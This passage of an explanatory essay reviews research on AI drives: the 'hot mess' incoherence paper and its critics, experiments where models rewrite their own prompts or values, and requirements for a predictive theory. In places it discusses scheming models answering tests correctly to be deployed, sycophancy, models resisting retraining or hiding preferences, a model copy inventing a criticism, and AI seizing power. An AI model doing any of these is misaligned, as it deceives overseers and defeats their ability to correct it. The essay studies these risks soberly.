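For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model improves from passing 10 percent of the time to 60 percent, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.6, whether or not its motives have changed. The relation is looser across many tests, and the multiple-choice measures are more complicated, but a model that has begun to succeed at a hard task will often show the same rise. The arithmetic can't explain the results for reasoning length, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest.

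Averaging also reduces error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from o4‑mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the better model in the earlier example averaged five answers, its variance would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.50 to about 0.17. This works for exam questions, but once an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's files, it can't average that action with others.

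### Does inconsistency make a wrong goal less likely?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal and more likely to cause something like industrial accidents. The idea goes back to a survey by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that more intelligent beings tend to be more of a "hot mess", with behaviour that serves no single goal.

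Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted one consistent set of goals. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. The more intelligent one group judged something to be, the less coherent the other group generally judged it.

The survey recorded the impressions of 11 people, which could mislead. We know far more about the conflicting aims of a famous person than about those of a beetle, and a beetle may look single-minded because it has so few options. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub thinks it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings. People have transformed the planet without agreeing on a goal, so a powerful AI could be dangerous even if its aims were muddled.

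The newer paper has drawn similar criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper gives "incoherence" a narrow technical definition and then relies on the word's ordinary meaning. A high share of variance in a model's errors does not show that the model lacks stable goals. Critics gave Sohl-Dickstein the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1, but it makes so few errors that it might be extremely good at pursuing a goal that people would hate.

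Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position than the reverse. He expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He is right that measurements can correct our intuitions, but they have to measure something relevant. A model that consistently gets a chemistry question wrong has a bias, probably caused by a misconception about chemistry rather than a goal. A scheming model that answers every test question correctly in order to be deployed would have no error to divide into bias and variance.

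Behaviour can also vary while a goal stays fixed. An assistant that wanted approval might flatter one user, agree with another and pretend to be frank with a third. Its responses would look scattered when measured against the right answer, although they all served the same drive. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post, argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experimental results can't support conclusions about the particular models tested, because they also fit an explanation that doesn't depend on those models.

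A commenter on RobertM's post found it absurd to suggest that agents are becoming less coherent while companies compete to build ones that stay coherent through longer tasks. Both could be true if a newer agent finishes many tasks that its predecessor could not, but fails in more varied ways when it reaches its limit. That would be consistent with Hägele and colleagues' data, but it would offer little reassurance about the tasks the agent does finish.

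Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which mostly had definite right answers. They worry that it would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because the other sources of error should shrink as models improve.

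An assistant whose raters reward flattery is in this situation. A weak assistant may flatter clumsily and fail to do it half the time. A stronger one trained on the same ratings would make fewer random mistakes and could flatter more reliably. So the results for exam questions give little reason to expect a drive for approval to become less consistent as capability grows.

### Ability and inclination

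Comparisons between models also tend to mix what a model can do with what it is inclined to do. When a newer model completes attacks that nobody requested in more of its simulated runs than an older one, it may be more inclined to attack or simply better at carrying attacks out. The rate at which a model completes an action is a product:

$$P(\text{completes}) = P(\text{attempts}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{attempts})$$

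Suppose an older, less capable model and a newer, more capable one both attempt an attack in 40 percent of runs. The older model succeeds in 15 percent of its attempts and the newer one in 75 percent. The older model therefore completes an attack in 6 percent of runs and the newer one in 30 percent, though both are equally inclined to attack. The newer model is still more dangerous, but to learn whether its drives had changed, a developer would have to count attempts as well as successes, or use a task both models could complete easily.

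Counting attempts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a weak model may never notice that an attack is possible. It could have the same drive as its successor and show no sign of it, like the assistant that preferred honest work until it became able to manipulate people. Researchers could point out the opportunity to both models, but doing so might make an attack more likely.

A model's ability also affects measurements of its preferences. A small model that misreads a question about a government shutdown will seem to have no settled view on the subject. Ajayi and colleagues partly addressed this by checking that models could recognise the better of two versions. More capable models may instead recognise a test and give the answer they predict the researchers want. If a new model flatters people less often than its predecessor in a standard test, its drive for approval may have weakened,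 or it may have learned what kinds of flattery the testers look for.

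## What do current models do when they can change their own instructions or values?

Language models that can rewrite their own instructions tend to keep stating the same few values, such as honesty and curiosity, however many times they revise them. They differ much more in whether they ever choose to stop revising. Rewriting instructions is a modest form of self-modification because the weights stay fixed, but researchers can observe it directly instead of asking a model what it would do.

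Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models control of their system prompts. A system prompt is text given to a model before a conversation to set out how it should behave. Each model started with an empty prompt and drafted a new version. It then held test conversations with a copy of itself using the draft and recorded how the copy did. It could then abandon the draft, adopt it, or declare that no further change would help. If it adopted the draft, it left a note for its successor, which repeated the process from the new prompt. Runs normally ended after 20 versions if the model hadn't stopped by then.

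Each model had three runs under each of three instructions, for 54 runs in total. One instruction set no goal, one told the model to make itself happier, and one told it to make itself better and let it decide what that meant. All three told the model that it was free to stop. The table shows how many runs ended because the model chose to stop.

| Model | No goal | Become happier | Become better | Total |
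|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok‑4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT‑5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT‑4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Both Claude models stopped every time, usually within three versions. GPT‑4o stopped in only 11 percent of its runs. Stroganov let one of the others continue to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped.

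### How the models rewrote themselves

Opus 4.5 rejected 72 percent of its own drafts, while GPT‑4o rejected 4 percent. In the longest run, GPT‑4o's prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words, but roughly 30 percent of its distinct words were new in each version. Between versions 49 and 50, it replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok‑4 once described adding "health literacy" to a list as a genuine step forward.

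When Gemini 3 Pro tried to make itself happier, it invented a series of characters. The first, the Weaver, enjoyed tying threads together. Gemini replaced it with the Gardener because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, then replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because looking after a garden seemed a burden. In one run, the main characters came back every four or five versions. A mind that revised its values like this would never reach reflective equilibrium, because it would keep finding fault with its previous values and replacing them.

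Sonnet 4.5 shortened its prompt instead, in one run from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It reasoned that values produce behaviour, so it didn't need instructions for applying them. This looks a little like the value systematization that Ngo describes, in which many values give way to a few simple ones, but it doesn't show that Sonnet's motives had become simpler. Sonnet's weights already held everything it needed to interpret those eight words, so it had little to write down.

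### Were the new versions any better?

Stroganov checked a sample of the changes that models made when they were trying to become better. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

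The models preferred the new prompt in 18 of 76 comparisons and the old prompt in 16. In the other 42, they had no consistent preference. So by the models' own judgement, their changes brought almost no overall improvement.

Opus 4.5 did best. The new prompt won 7 of its 10 comparisons, and the old prompt won 1. Most of the gains for the two Claude models came from the first version, which replaced an empty prompt. Across all the models, excluding first versions, the new prompt won 9 comparisons, the old prompt won 11, and 40 had no consistent winner. GPT‑5.1 made itself worse more often than better, because its longer prompts led to wordier and less concrete answers. The audit left out Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available.

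GPT‑4o had no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons, which could mean that its changes had no effect on its answers. But a judge that guessed at random would pick the same answer twice about half the time. The chance that it would reverse itself in all 20 comparisons is

$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

GPT‑4o was therefore probably choosing by position, for example by always picking the first answer. A better judge might have found real differences. Either way, GPT‑4o couldn't reliably detect whether a change had helped, so it had no good basis for deciding when to stop.

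Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found none that considered whether one good test conversation might have been due to chance. In theory, an agent that accepts slightly harmful changes can eventually lose its original goal, and these models had no reliable way to notice such changes.

### Do the values last, or only the words?

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onward. None of the models adopted deception or power as a value. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. The differences were small, but they suggest that the values came from training and the rewriting only revealed them.

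In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped all its words for at least one of four values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty. A model can drop the words and still hold the value. Sonnet's eight words don't mention helping anyone, for example, but it may have stayed just as helpful. Keeping the words is also weak evidence that a model holds the value. An assistant with a drive for approval would have good reason to write that it values honesty, because people approve of honesty. Only the audit compared the models' answers, and it measured which was better rather than which was more honest.

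The study provides little evidence about capability either. The models came from four companies, were trained differently, and had instructions that Stroganov couldn't see. GPT‑5.1 stopped more often than the older GPT‑4o, but Gemini 3 Pro, released at about the same time as GPT‑5.1, rarely stopped. Each model had only three runs per instruction, so a single run changes its rate for that instruction by 33 percentage points. A model may also have continued only because it interpreted the task as requiring it. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs when they had no goal, but in 7 of 18 when their goal was to become better.

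### Agents with assigned values

Researchers can also choose an agent's stated values and see how they affect its work. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) did this with Claude Opus 5 in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. The agent improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Only its saved code carried over from one session to the next, but it began every session by reading an instruction file that included a short statement of values.

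The four statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Liang and colleagues told the "openness" agents to prefer bold changes and never to regard the work as finished. They told the "conservation" agents to take small, proven steps and to stop once a problem was solved. The "enhancement" statement was about beating other people's records, and the "transcendence" statement was about being useful to everyone the work might affect. For comparison, some agents read that they had no values, and others read a passage about evening light and birdsong. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six programming tasks and scored the programs on problems the agents hadn't seen.

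They compared the groups with a measure called Cliff's delta. If $X$ is the score of a random run with some set of values and $Y$ is the score of a random run with none, then

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

A value of 0 means neither group tends to win, and 1 means the first group always wins. Across all six tasks, openness scored +0.38, so if there were no ties, agents with that statement would have won about 69 percent of the comparisons. Conservation scored −0.27 and transcendence −0.16. Enhancement and the passage about birdsong made no clear difference.

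The contrast was sharpest in a contest problem in which the program has to draw a net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Every openness run beat every conservation run. The openness agents had all adopted more flexible ways of searching for a good shape, while the conservation agents had all kept searching column by column.

The statements also mattered more when the agents had more freedom. In the number puzzle 2048, the six groups' average scores were much further apart when agents could rewrite the whole program than when they could only adjust its settings. If drives work the same way, they could have more influence on what a system does as its options grow. But the effect didn't increase steadily with the strength of the model. On the fishing problem, the openness group outscored the conservation group by about 60,000 points with Opus 5 and by about 86,000 with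 the weaker Claude Sonnet. With Claude Haiku, the weakest of the three, the two groups scored about the same.

### What happened when agents could revise their values

In another experiment on the fishing problem, Liang and colleagues let agents edit their value statements in every session. The gap between the best and worst groups' average scores shrank by about two-thirds.

| Starting values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, agent could revise them |
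|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Birdsong passage | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Only the changes for openness and conservation were statistically clear. The agents' scores moved closer together, but that doesn't show that the agents had reflected and come to want similar things. Liang and colleagues report from a preliminary reading that most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length. An agent whose statement had filled up with advice about drawing nets might have paid less attention to the original lines. The assigned values would then have lost influence without the agents coming to agree.

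The scores fit this explanation better than the idea that the agents were discovering which values worked. The openness group's average fell, and the average over all six groups barely changed. If the agents had been discovering what worked, the openness group should have stayed where it was and the other groups should have moved toward openness. The agents may have been moving back toward how Opus 5 works when nobody assigns it values.

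An ideal agent would have judged each revision by the values it already had. The conservation statement even included an instruction never to redirect the agent's objective, yet that group's results changed more than any other group's. So the agents may not have judged changes by their assigned statements. If they had a standard, it was probably in the weights, which stayed the same throughout.

Researchers could separate motivation from wording by giving the revised statements to new agents working on a different task, which Liang and colleagues did not do. If the values themselves had become alike, those agents should behave alike on the new task too, whereas advice about nets would not affect their behavior there.

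### What an AI would need to change all of itself

An agent that edits its instructions leaves most of itself untouched. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask what a program would need if it were to change any part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. They argue that it would need a complete description of itself and a way to read that description. They write such a program as

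$$e = \phi(H) \,\|\, H$$

Here $H$ is the working part of the program, $\phi(H)$ is a description of $H$, and $e$ is the whole program, with the two parts joined end to end. The program decodes the description to recover $H$ and copies the description unchanged to recover the rest. This avoids an infinite regress in which the description would also have to describe itself. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that could build copies of itself. The machine followed a blueprint to build the new machine and then gave it a copy of the blueprint.

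Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with this structure can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. Conversely, they prove that any program that can fully direct its own modification must have this structure, provided it is finite and has no outside source of information about itself. Neither result shows that the changes would be good. They also prove that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement, so their self-improving program evaluates only what it can observe in a simulation of limited length.

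Today's models don't appear to meet the requirement. An agent such as the one built on Opus 5 can edit its notes and tools but not its underlying model. A model on its own would need a description of its weights, and there is no evidence that any deployed model can read or control them. At one word per weight, writing out a small model's 7 billion weights would take 7,000 times as many words as a model with a million-word limit can read at once. A shorter description might be enough, but nobody has one. Zhang and colleagues present this as an assessment of current designs, not as something their theorem proves.

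The argument assumes that the program is self-contained, which limits what it implies for real systems. A real AI could experiment on copies of itself, consult another AI or run a training procedure. Developers already change models' drives without a full description of their weights, and Chen and colleagues have had AIs train other models to behave better. So an AI without a complete description of itself could still change its drives a great deal, though with less control over the result.

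A system that could reach any version of its own code could also reach versions without its safety rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that something the system can't edit has to enforce those rules. The experiment with Opus 5 had roughly this setup, with separate software restoring the original safety rules before each session, even when the agent was free to revise its values.

### Can models tell us what they value?

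Researchers can also ask models whether they would like to be different. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) had models compare every pair of 32 qualities and choose which mattered more for their ideal self. The models ranked moral qualities first, a clear understanding of themselves next, and self-esteem last. The order stayed much the same when the improvement came with a downside or when someone else made the choice. Models gave more weight to self-esteem when the improvement was for another AI assistant.

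Yazan cautions that it is unclear whether answers like these reflect stable preferences. Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the ranking resembles that goal. A model that endorsed its training would rank the qualities this way, but so would one that had only learned what an assistant should say about itself. We can't tell the two apart by getting the same answer to differently worded questions.

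Evidence on how well models know themselves is mixed, according to a review by Zhang and colleagues. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour could, which suggests that the first model has some knowledge of itself beyond what its behaviour shows. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on judgements about grammar and found no such advantage. Vaugrante and colleagues found that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, in line with their behaviour. But a model that correctly predicts that it will agree with people may still not know whether it has a drive for approval.

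A test conversation in Stroganov's study shows how such reports can go wrong. Opus 4.5 asked a copy of itself what it would change about its instructions, and the copy replied that they used the word "sycophancy" too often. The word wasn't in them, and when Opus pointed this out, the copy admitted it had made up the criticism. If Opus had trusted the report, it would have tried to fix a problem that didn't exist.

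A model might also have a reason to give a false report. Some models have acted to keep their preferences from being retrained, and a model willing to do that might hide its preferences if an honest answer could lead developers to change them.

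## What would a predictive theory need, and why is there none?

A model's account of its own drives may be mistaken or dishonest, so its developers need another way to find out what it will pursue. Suppose a company plans to train a more capable successor to the assistant that has a drive to help and a drive for approval, and wants to know beforehand how the successor will treat its users. To predict this, a theory would have to meet six requirements. Each existing theory meets some of them, usually only in simplified cases, but none meets all six.

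### Six requirements

Measuring the strength of a drive, such as the drive for approval, requires a unit. The share of conversations in which the assistant flatters someone is a poor unit, because it depends on what else the assistant could have said. A trade-off rate might work better. Suppose the assistant will make a report up to 5 points worse to raise the user's approval by 10 points. It then gives up as much as half a point of quality for each point of approval. If this rate measures a drive, it should be about the same in other tasks. An assistant with a rate of 0.5 when commenting on business plans and 3 when commenting on poems would seem to have two separate habits, or one drive that researchers had described wrongly.

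A theory also has to predict which drives a system will start with, given the text, examples and rewards that developers plan to use in training. For example, it might predict how often raters could reward flattery before an assistant acquired a drive for approval.

Developers need a law that predicts how each drive's influence will change when the system has new options, new concepts or more time to think. For example, a drive for approval that saturates may leave a capable assistant's behaviour unchanged, while one that doesn't may lead it to manipulate people. The law would have to distinguish these cases using only what researchers can measure in the weaker assistant.

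The drives a system keeps when it examines itself depend on the rule it uses to judge them. A predictive theory would have to identify which drives the system uses as standards and which it treats as tools, and work out whether small differences between drives grow or shrink as the system reflects.

Drives may also change after release, as the model interacts with other agents and continues to learn. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect the data it is trained on. A flattering assistant might attract users who enjoy flattery, and their ratings might then make it more flattering. A theory that treats the training data as fixed would miss this feedback.

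Finally, to test how far the theory can be trusted, its proponents would have to publish forecasts, with a stated margin of error, before anyone tested the next model. Explaining results afterwards is much easier. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that successful results in AI usually come from exploration and seldom from confirming a prediction. One exception is the scaling laws, which relate a network's size, data and computing power to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training material. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, so some properties of a trained network are predictable, and developers can estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. But loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and two models with the same loss could respond very differently to a bad business plan.

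### How to test a forecast

Suppose the company has four models from one family, each more capable than the last, and is still training a fifth. Researchers write 200 situations in which pleasing the user conflicts with doing the work well. They choose tasks that all the models can do, so they don't mistake a gain in ability for a change in drives. They measure how much quality each of the four models gives up for approval and use the results to set the unknown numbers in their theory.

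Before testing the fifth model, the researchers write down how often they expect it to flatter people and how uncertain they are, and give the forecast to someone outside the company. Some of the test situations should include options the earlier models never had, because a theory that works only on familiar choices wouldn't help answer the company's question.

A simple rule can score the result. If the forecast is $m$ percent with a standard deviation of $s$, and the fifth model flatters people $x$ percent of the time, the penalty is

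$$\ln s + \frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

A lower penalty is better. Suppose the theory forecasts 20 percent with a standard deviation of 5, and a rival forecast, based on the assumption that the fifth model will behave like the fourth, is 35 percent with a standard deviation of 10. If the result is 24 percent, the theory's penalty is 1.93 and the rival's is 2.91. If the result is 38 percent, the theory's penalty is 8.09 and the rival's is 2.35. The rule rewards a precise forecast that is nearly right and heavily penalises a confident mistake.

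A theory needs to be tested against a rival that predicts no change, because many drives may hardly change from one model to the next, and the rival would then often be right. Beating it once could be luck, so researchers would need to repeat the test with other drives and later models. Four models are very few to fit a theory to, since a curve with four adjustable numbers can pass through any four points and may still be useless for predicting the fifth. Mazeika and colleagues used utilities fitted to language models to predict choices they had left out of the fitting, but the same models had made those choices.

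### How the candidates compare

The table sets six candidate theories against the requirements.

| Theory | Unit for a drive | From training to first drives | Change with capability | Rule for judging itself | Other agents and continued learning | Forecasts with stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal-agent theory | Assumes a utility function | No | Partly, for a fixed goal | Yes, the present goal | Partly, through bargains | No |
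| Behavioural selection | No | Partly, by fitness | Partly, as new motives become possible | No | No | No |
| Value systematization | No | No | A direction only, usually toward simpler values | Partly, simplicity against conservatism | No | No |
| Fitted utilities | Partly, from stated choices | No | Past trends only | No | No | Only for more choices by the same model |
| Interpretability | Partly, from internal activity | No | No | No | No | Only for interventions on the same model |
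| Developmental theory | Measures complexity, not strength | Partly, in small networks | No | No | No | Direction only, in small networks |

The partial theories do not combine into a full one. Behavioural selection could supply the first set of drives, and ideal-agent theory could predict what the system does with them, but ideal-agent theory starts from a single utility function, which training may not produce. Utilities fitted to models' choices could connect the two theories if those choices were consistent enough, but models often choose inconsistently between options that are close in value.

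Interpretability could supply a better unit, because researchers can use it to look for drives inside the system instead of inferring them from behaviour. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, counts 11 papers on explaining models in 2026, up from 2 the year before. Most of the revival comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

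*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses two standard methods to find out how a model matches brackets. A probe checks whether researchers can read some quantity, such as the number of brackets still open, from the network's internal activity. An intervention removes or alters part of that activity and measures how the output changes. Researchers need interventions as well as probes because a network can carry information that it never uses.

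Any assistant that understands people will probably represent how pleased a user is likely to be, so finding that information with a probe wouldn't show that the assistant seeks approval. If removing the information made the assistant franker, that would be stronger evidence that it does. But if removing it had little effect, the assistant might still seek approval, because another part of the network might do the same job. Even a complete map of the present assistant wouldn't let the company predict its successor's drives, because training will produce a new set of weights.

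### How data shape structure

Researchers working on developmental theory try to fill this gap by studying how a network's internal structure forms during training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose that patterns in the training data determine which structures form, and that these structures determine how the network behaves in situations it never trained on. Developers already rely on the first link when they choose examples and ratings to make a model helpful. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers understand neither link and so can't be confident about what they will get.

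A small example shows why the middle step matters. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained networks to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correct. In a correct sequence such as "(())", each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. They left out of training every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the order or by only counting the brackets. Networks that learned different rules scored the same in training but gave opposite answers on the omitted sequences.

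The assistant's drives to help and to win approval are similar because they often earn the same score. In developmental theory, the outcome also depends on how simple each solution is for the network. The measure of simplicity comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of learning.

The measure depends on how much the weights can vary without making the network worse. Suppose the network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, $u+v$, and the best sum is zero. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. If the extra loss is $(u+v)^2$, the settings with an extra loss below some limit $\epsilon$ form a long strip. Cutting the limit to a quarter makes the strip half as wide, so half the settings remain. If the data fixed both weights separately, the extra loss might instead be $u^2+v^2$. The acceptable settings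 would then form a disc, and the same cut would leave only a quarter of them.

In general, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The number $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. A low $\lambda$ means that many nearby settings work about equally well, and the theory counts such a solution as simple. Ngo had no satisfactory measure of how simple a value is. The coefficient is a precise measure of simplicity, but it applies to a network's solution or to part of the network, and researchers would still have to find out which part corresponds to a value.

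Simplicity affects what Bayesian inference favours. Bayesian inference begins with probability spread over all possible weights and shifts it toward those that explain the data. After $n$ examples, we can compare two solutions by calculating for each one

$$F \approx n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss per example. The solution with the lower $F$ receives more probability. The first term penalises bad predictions and the second penalises complexity. Because $n$ grows much faster than $\ln n$, accuracy wins in the end, but a simpler and less accurate solution can lead for a long time.

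Suppose raters occasionally notice flattery, so that a drive to help fits their ratings better than a drive for approval by 0.01 per example. Suppose also that the drive for approval is simpler, with a $\lambda$ lower by 20. After 10,000 examples, the drive to help gains 100 from its better fit but loses 184 for its complexity, so inference favours the drive for approval. Inference switches to the drive to help at about 20,000 examples, and by 50,000 that drive gains 500 and loses 216. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could reward exactly the right behaviour and still get the wrong drive. If the two drives fitted the ratings equally well, inference would favour the simpler one however many examples the developer added.

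Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear that this will often work against good values. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a crude rule that agrees with them in most cases may be much simpler. They add that developers often compress finished models to run them on phones, which sacrifices accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse. But the simpler solution isn't always worse. In an experiment they cite, small networks first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training examples.

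That experiment also bears on the theory's weakest assumption, which is that training favours the same solutions as Bayesian inference. Developers train networks by adjusting the weights a little at a time, and nobody has proved that the assumption holds for this process. The networks behaved as the theory would predict if continued training had the same effect as more data, but Wang and Murfet still describe the connection as a hypothesis.

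### Choosing the data to get the structure

If data shape structure, developers might be able to work backwards from the structure they want. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They measure how a network's internal structure would respond if each training example counted slightly more. For small changes, the response is

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

Here $dh$ lists the changes in how much each example counts, $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in structure, and the table of numbers $\chi$ relates the two. Researchers can choose the $d\mu$ they want and solve for the smallest $dh$ that should produce it, if one exists.

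Wang and Murfet first tried this on language models with 3 million weights. Such models usually develop a circuit that detects repeated phrases, so that after "the cat" has appeared once, they predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. Wang and Murfet changed how much the relevant words counted in training and trained four models at each setting. When the words counted for nothing, the circuit almost never formed. When they counted two or four times as much as usual, it formed sooner. This isn't very surprising, since a network is unlikely to learn a skill that never improves its score.

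Wang and Murfet also tried the method on the bracket networks, which were a harder test. They looked for examples that made one rule more complex without affecting the other, and generated more of them. Both rules gave the same answer on every added example, so the new data still fit both equally well. They then trained 100 new networks on each set of data and tested them on the sequences left out of training. Networks that check the order of the brackets score near 100 percent on these sequences, and networks that count brackets score near 0.

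With the original data, the average score was 31 percent. Wang and Murfet predicted that one kind of added example would favour counting, and all 100 networks trained on it learned to count, with an average score of 0.4 percent. They expected another kind to favour checking the order, and the average rose to 49.7 percent. They had meant this second kind to make counting more complex, but it instead made both rules simpler, and checking the order became the simpler of the two. They suspect this happened because their equation holds only for tiny changes in the data, and their changes were larger.

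Of the candidates, this one comes closest to meeting the requirement for a link between training and the first set of drives. It suggests that developers could influence which drive an assistant acquires even through examples where helping and pleasing lead to the same answer. But the bracket researchers knew both rules in advance, had networks that followed each one, and knew which sequences would tell them apart. Nobody has the equivalent for an assistant's drives. The mistaken prediction about complexity is also a concern, because a theory that gives the right result for the wrong reason may fail in the next case.

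Researchers have begun to apply the method to larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to reward models, which can learn to score answers by superficial features that happened to accompany good answers in the training data. The method reweights each pair of answers so that the retrained model relies less on those features. This is closer to the assistant's problem, since reward models can be a source of sycophancy.

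Ji and colleagues tested whether the theory's measurements match what interpretability finds in a language model with a billion weights. They examined 144 parts of the model at 154 points in its training. A part's effect on bracket matching tended to change when the sensitivity of the model's predictions to that part's weights changed, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and such measurements can't by themselves identify which computation has changed. They also found that the usual way of estimating $\lambda$ in models this large moves the weights so far that the model's predictions change, so earlier estimates may not describe the trained network well. Even in a model this large, the behavior they studied was bracket matching, and a drive for approval would be much harder to define, let alone locate.

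### Why there is no such theory

Developers grow language models instead of designing them, and nobody writes the weights by hand. Engineers did write the chess program Deep Blue by hand, so they could inspect any piece of its code and see what it contributed. Nguyen notes that researchers often can't tell whether to explain a language model's behaviour by single neurons, whole layers, the training process or the data. They have also had less commercial reason to find out, because more data and computing power have kept improving performance without an explanation.

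Soares argued in 2023 that AI was a science when researchers were trying to work out how minds function, and that most of the field has since stopped trying. He thinks interpretability research could help make it one again. In his view, scientists would show understanding by writing programs by hand that do what only trained networks can do now, and by finding a system's strange failures before anyone encounters them by accident. Several teams with this ability could offer competing accounts of how the next system would think. He expects that without such a science, regulators will be unable to tell a real solution from a model that merely says nothing offensive. Published forecasts would help regulators, who can check whether a forecast came true without understanding the theory behind it.

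Understanding how models work would also carry a risk. Soares expects the inside of a language model to be an inefficient tangle, and thinks that anyone who learned to untangle it well enough to direct the model's motives could also make the model more capable. He suspects the gains in capability would come first. If he is right, publishing a partial theory could speed the arrival of systems that the theory can't yet predict.

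Another obstacle is that different drives can produce the same behaviour in training. Researchers can run more tests, but to tell the drives apart they have to know in which situations the drives would lead to different behaviour. *From Interpretability to Control* cites a proof that a fixed set of tests on a model's outputs can't guarantee that the model will remain aligned after an update. Such tests can still provide evidence, but evidence from tests alone will usually fit several theories. Nguyen adds that researchers often propose their explanations only after seeing the behaviour.

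No one has experience with the situations that matter most, either. Soares compares this with choosing a dictator. Bob might behave well when you let him pretend to rule your town, but he knows the townspeople can still stop him. Being able to order an army to intimidate parliament is a different kind of temptation. Likewise, a company can test an AI by giving it pretend power, but an AI with real power would face a choice it had never faced before.

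The company could try to make the pretence so convincing that the AI thinks exactly as it would with real power. But the company would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether this had worked. Soares concludes that some part of the design has to rest on theory the first time a mistake may be impossible to correct. He observes that new theories often fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, and only small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, showed that it would fail at extreme speeds.

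This argument is strongest if an AI goes from having no chance of taking power to having a good one in a single step. Developers who raise capability in small, tested steps would need their theory to predict less at each step. They could also give an AI tasks similar to those they had already tested. Soares himself says that Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, and so favours using powerful AI only for the smallest task that would be enough. But both precautions still require some theory, because someone has to judge which differences between the old task and the new one matter.

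Finally, measuring a drive may change it or make the measure worthless. Nguyen points out that in AI the measures of progress are also the targets that developers train systems to reach. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 candidate models have a strong drive for approval. The company tests for the drive, detects it in 40 of them, and discards those 40. Of the 60 models that remain, 10 still have the drive. The test looked reliable because it caught 80 percent of the models with the drive, but it will catch none of these 10.

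Training a single model against the test could similarly teach it to avoid only the kinds of flattery the test covers. Published tests can also end up in later models' training data. Researchers can keep some tests secret and use them only once, but even a secret test may soon measure the wrong thing, because new models keep appearing with new abilities.

### Is such a theory possible?

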